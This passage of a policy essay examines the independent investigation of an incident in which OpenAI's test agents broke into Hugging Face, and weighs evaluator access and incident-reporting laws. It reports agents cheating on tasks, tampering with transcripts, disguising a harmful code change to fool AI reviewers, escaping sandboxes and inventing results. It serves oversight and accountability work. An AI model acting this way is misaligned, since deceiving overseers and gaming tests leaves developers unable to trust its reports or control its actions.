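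Removing the impossible tasks might have removed the agents' reason to attack, since the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones with such tasks. Guarding the answers more closely would have left that reason in place. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. If the same share applies to tasks, at least 269 of the 898 cannot be solved as intended, yet OpenAI found only 198 that no model had ever solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models passed about 70 tasks by a route the designers did not intend.

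Forlini had noticed that OpenAI's report left out the agents' instructions, and the investigation also partly fills that gap. Under the instructions, each agent had to use one specified flaw, and any other approach would fail the test, so the agents had clear notice that they were breaking the rules. The agents had also altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, which is why a developer needs a copy of its records that the system under test cannot reach.

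### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records the team saw date from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. They also agreed to leave out OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The team therefore did not assess OpenAI's decisions on 27 June and 7 July to let testing go ahead, although both fell within the period.

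The origin of the behaviour, the earlier events in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems were also out of scope. METR had proposed a broader investigation in late July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Outside investigators would run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The investigation could take weeks or months.

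At OpenAI, the team could not run the research prototype behind about 95 percent of the agents because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible precaution, and OpenAI says its own researchers had no access either. But it meant the team could not do the kind of replay that changed Anthropic's view of its own incidents.

The team's technical independence was also incomplete by IEEE's standard. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One person would need more than 30 years of working hours to read 1,300 transcripts, even at one million tokens each. The team therefore relied on AI agents for most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent of the attackers.

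Wijk later called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In one case, an attacking agent gave a harmful software change an innocent description. The AI reader did not point out the deception, and a second AI reader suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh, since other agents had approved the change. The team checked what they could by hand but expect that they missed some errors. They also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them.

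METR had more financial independence, since it had no fee to lose, but OpenAI could decline to invite it next time. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they were conscious a damaging report might discourage AI developers from calling in outsiders, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but a reader can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter. Gujarat's auditors had a similar, financial reason to keep their clients happy.

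OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation. The team's private report contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the team paraphrased others. In return, the team could state at the front of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything else important to their conclusions, and they said it had not.

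The Indian Express objects that OpenAI dictated the investigation's terms, narrowed its scope and allowed only a few days on site, so the full story may still be missing. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI had invited the researchers in. Both points are fair, but the criticism is strongest against treating the investigation as confirmation of OpenAI's report. The team did not see that report before publication or check its claims, and OpenAI drew partly on the team's findings when writing it, so agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

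### Other ways of letting outsiders in

In May 2026, METR published a review of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. In June, it published its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's system for monitoring agents, as described in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

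In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A critical account by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms. The main arrangements compare as follows:

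| Outside check | Access | Independence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of four developers | Their most capable internal models and non-public information | Developers took part by choice | METR published a report with 44 incidents |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | The model and its raw reasoning | METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text |
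| Review of OpenAI's monitoring | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI accompanied the researchers and supplied their devices | A broad summary only, without revealing what OpenAI removed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and staff | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential details |
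| Accenture at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Anthropic pays, and the two already run a joint business group | Not yet settled |

In the 44 incidents in METR's review, agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by leaving a sandbox or inventing results. METR looked at four companies, so it could show that the problem occurred at more than one. Like NHTSA's crash counts, though, the number of incidents can't be used as a rate.

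Publication terms vary even between the same organisations. When METR (2025) reviewed the methods behind a set of OpenAI's safety experiments, it made 17 recommendations, but the scope was deliberately narrow and OpenAI had to approve the published account. OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring system, while the public got a summary. The full findings reached the people who could fix the weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, a step that engineers expect in a problem-reporting system.

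Apollo's agreement is better in one respect, since OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. But it can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager dismissed an alert in a meeting. Apollo can check the engineer's account if OpenAI keeps a log with the manager's decision and reasons. Otherwise, Apollo may only be able to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

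The other OpenAI agreements are narrower. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's tests of model behaviour and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, as it did the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and can set its own priorities within that run. METR had also asked to examine internal incidents, and OpenAI concedes that the agreed scope is smaller than METR proposed.

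According to thezvi, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and their access falls well short of what the company promised in September. For example, they can't read internal staff messages and can talk to only some employees. An evaluator might therefore find an agent misbehaving in a training run without learning who saw the alert or why they let the run continue. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so later ones may go further.

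According to the same account, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. All three regard the new terms as a retreat, though their dispute with OpenAI is a reason for some caution about their view. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees warier of talking to evaluators.

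Anthropic's choice of Accenture conflicts with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has such business with Anthropic. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profit groups that would use their own money.

Government testers avoid that conflict. The UK's AI Security Institute is a publicly funded state research body that publishes its own findings, though it still needs developers to give it access to unreleased models. It has published an incident report on unauthorised behaviour by agents during its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that models had also gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside organisations. It blamed the tests' configuration and controls, as well as the models' growing abilities. Independent testers can therefore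 make the same mistakes as developers, and need their own incident records.

### What companies must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Act covers four kinds of incident:

- death or injury after someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model;
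- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage;
- death or injury because the developer lost control of a model;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three apply only after someone has suffered harm. The fourth can apply without harm, but it excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The law could still cover deception in other tests, such as a model deceiving its developer during an ordinary coding test.

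A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured. The fourth category comes closer, because the agents tried to deceive their graders and ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not of deception. But the deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar break-outs at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

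New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice gives the details:

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four kinds above | Close to California's definition | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
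| Events inside tests | Yes, if they meet the definition, but not deception that a test was designed to elicit | Much as in California | Doubtful for a model that is not yet on the market |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
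| Who oversees it | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the Attorney General enforces the law | A new state office and the Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office |

The European rules come nearest to covering the attack on Hugging Face, because the code makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable even if nobody is hurt. But the AI Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That exclusion probably applies to the prototype, though not necessarily to GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the code, developers should also keep their records of a serious incident for at least five years.

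Shorter deadlines would have made no difference in July, because OpenAI disclosed the attack the day after linking it to its agents. California's deadline runs only from when a developer discovers an incident, so Anthropic could still have reported its January break-in on time in August. Unless the law also sets a minimum standard for monitoring, this rule favours developers that seldom search their transcripts, much as the federal crash order favours carmakers with poor data.

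OpenAI has proposed a similar rule. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company says SB 53 should require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have covered the earlier warning on 27 June, when the agents were scanning OpenAI's own network. The law would also need to require developers to report what they find.

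### Who checks the reports

California relies mostly on developers to identify their own incidents. Members of the public can also report them, so outside testers can tell the state about incidents a developer has not reported. Every three months, large developers must also send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. These assessments could alert officials to a problem before it causes harm, but they summarise the company's view of its risks rather than record what happened in its tests.

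A developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. This penalty, like the federal penalties for carmakers, does little to make a company look for incidents. To catch a wrong classification, someone outside the company would have to compare a sample of its test records with its reports.

Illinois has come closest to this. Its SB 315, passed in 2026, is the first American law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). As in Gujarat, the law's value will probably depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether anyone repeats part of their work. An auditor of incident records would also need access to transcripts that the developer thought unimportant.

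In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies agreed to use independent external auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company can legally define the audit narrowly or withdraw. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI linked its November agreements with the four evaluators to its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Congress has not made reporting compulsory, although Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that both incidents and containment failures should be reportable. Containment failures would include an agent escaping its sandbox without doing any damage.

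### Secrecy, cost and legal risk

AI companies worry that evaluators could take valuable information to competitors, according to The Straits Times. The concern is reasonable, since METR now works with several rival developers. But a company can protect its secrets without controlling an evaluator's conclusions. The researchers who reviewed OpenAI's monitoring used the company's devices, which never left the building. A regulator could also receive a confidential version of the report, with a public statement identifying the conclusions readers can't check.

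Even justified redactions withhold useful information. OpenAI removed some details of how much computing the agents could use, although large computing budgets had helped some of them keep working for days. Another developer trying to set a safe limit on computing would want those details.

Cost is a weaker objection to investigating serious incidents. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year. The $400,000 of credits for the Hugging Face investigation is 0.2 percent of that yearly amount. This excludes OpenAI's staff time, and a study of the causes in training would cost more. Investigating every strange run in the same depth would be wasteful, so METR proposes that companies log incidents systematically and investigate only the worst in depth. Companies could also investigate a random sample of the minor entries.

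Qualified evaluators may be harder to find than funding. METR carried out or took part in most of the outside checks described here and, according to Tom's Guide, is also investigating Anthropic's incidents. If METR fell out with a large developer, few other evaluators could replace it. Excluding every firm with commercial ties would make the shortage worse. The European code allows for this shortage by letting a developer go without an outside evaluator if it has searched properly and found nobody suitable. This exemption is practical, but developers could use it as an easy excuse to avoid outside checks.

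Some of the work, however, does not need rare expertise. An ordinary auditor could draw 200 alerts at random and check that each has a log entry, a named decision-maker and a reason. If 5 percent of all alerts lacked an entry, the auditor would expect to find about ten in the sample. Specialists could then spend their time on cases where judging whether the recorded reason is sound requires knowledge of AI.

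Companies also have reason to worry about lawsuits. In November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. A lawyer at another company might conclude that not counting near misses is safer.

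That would offer little protection, because the transcripts exist whether or not anyone classifies them, and the state sued even though SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the attack. A good log could help a company show that it took a warning seriously and had grounds for its decision, but it could also show that managers ignored the warning, so the fear has some basis. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but the underlying records may still be used in court. Lawmakers could go further by limiting penalties for companies that promptly report a near miss, as the FAA does for pilots who report to NASA, while keeping full penalties for those that conceal one.
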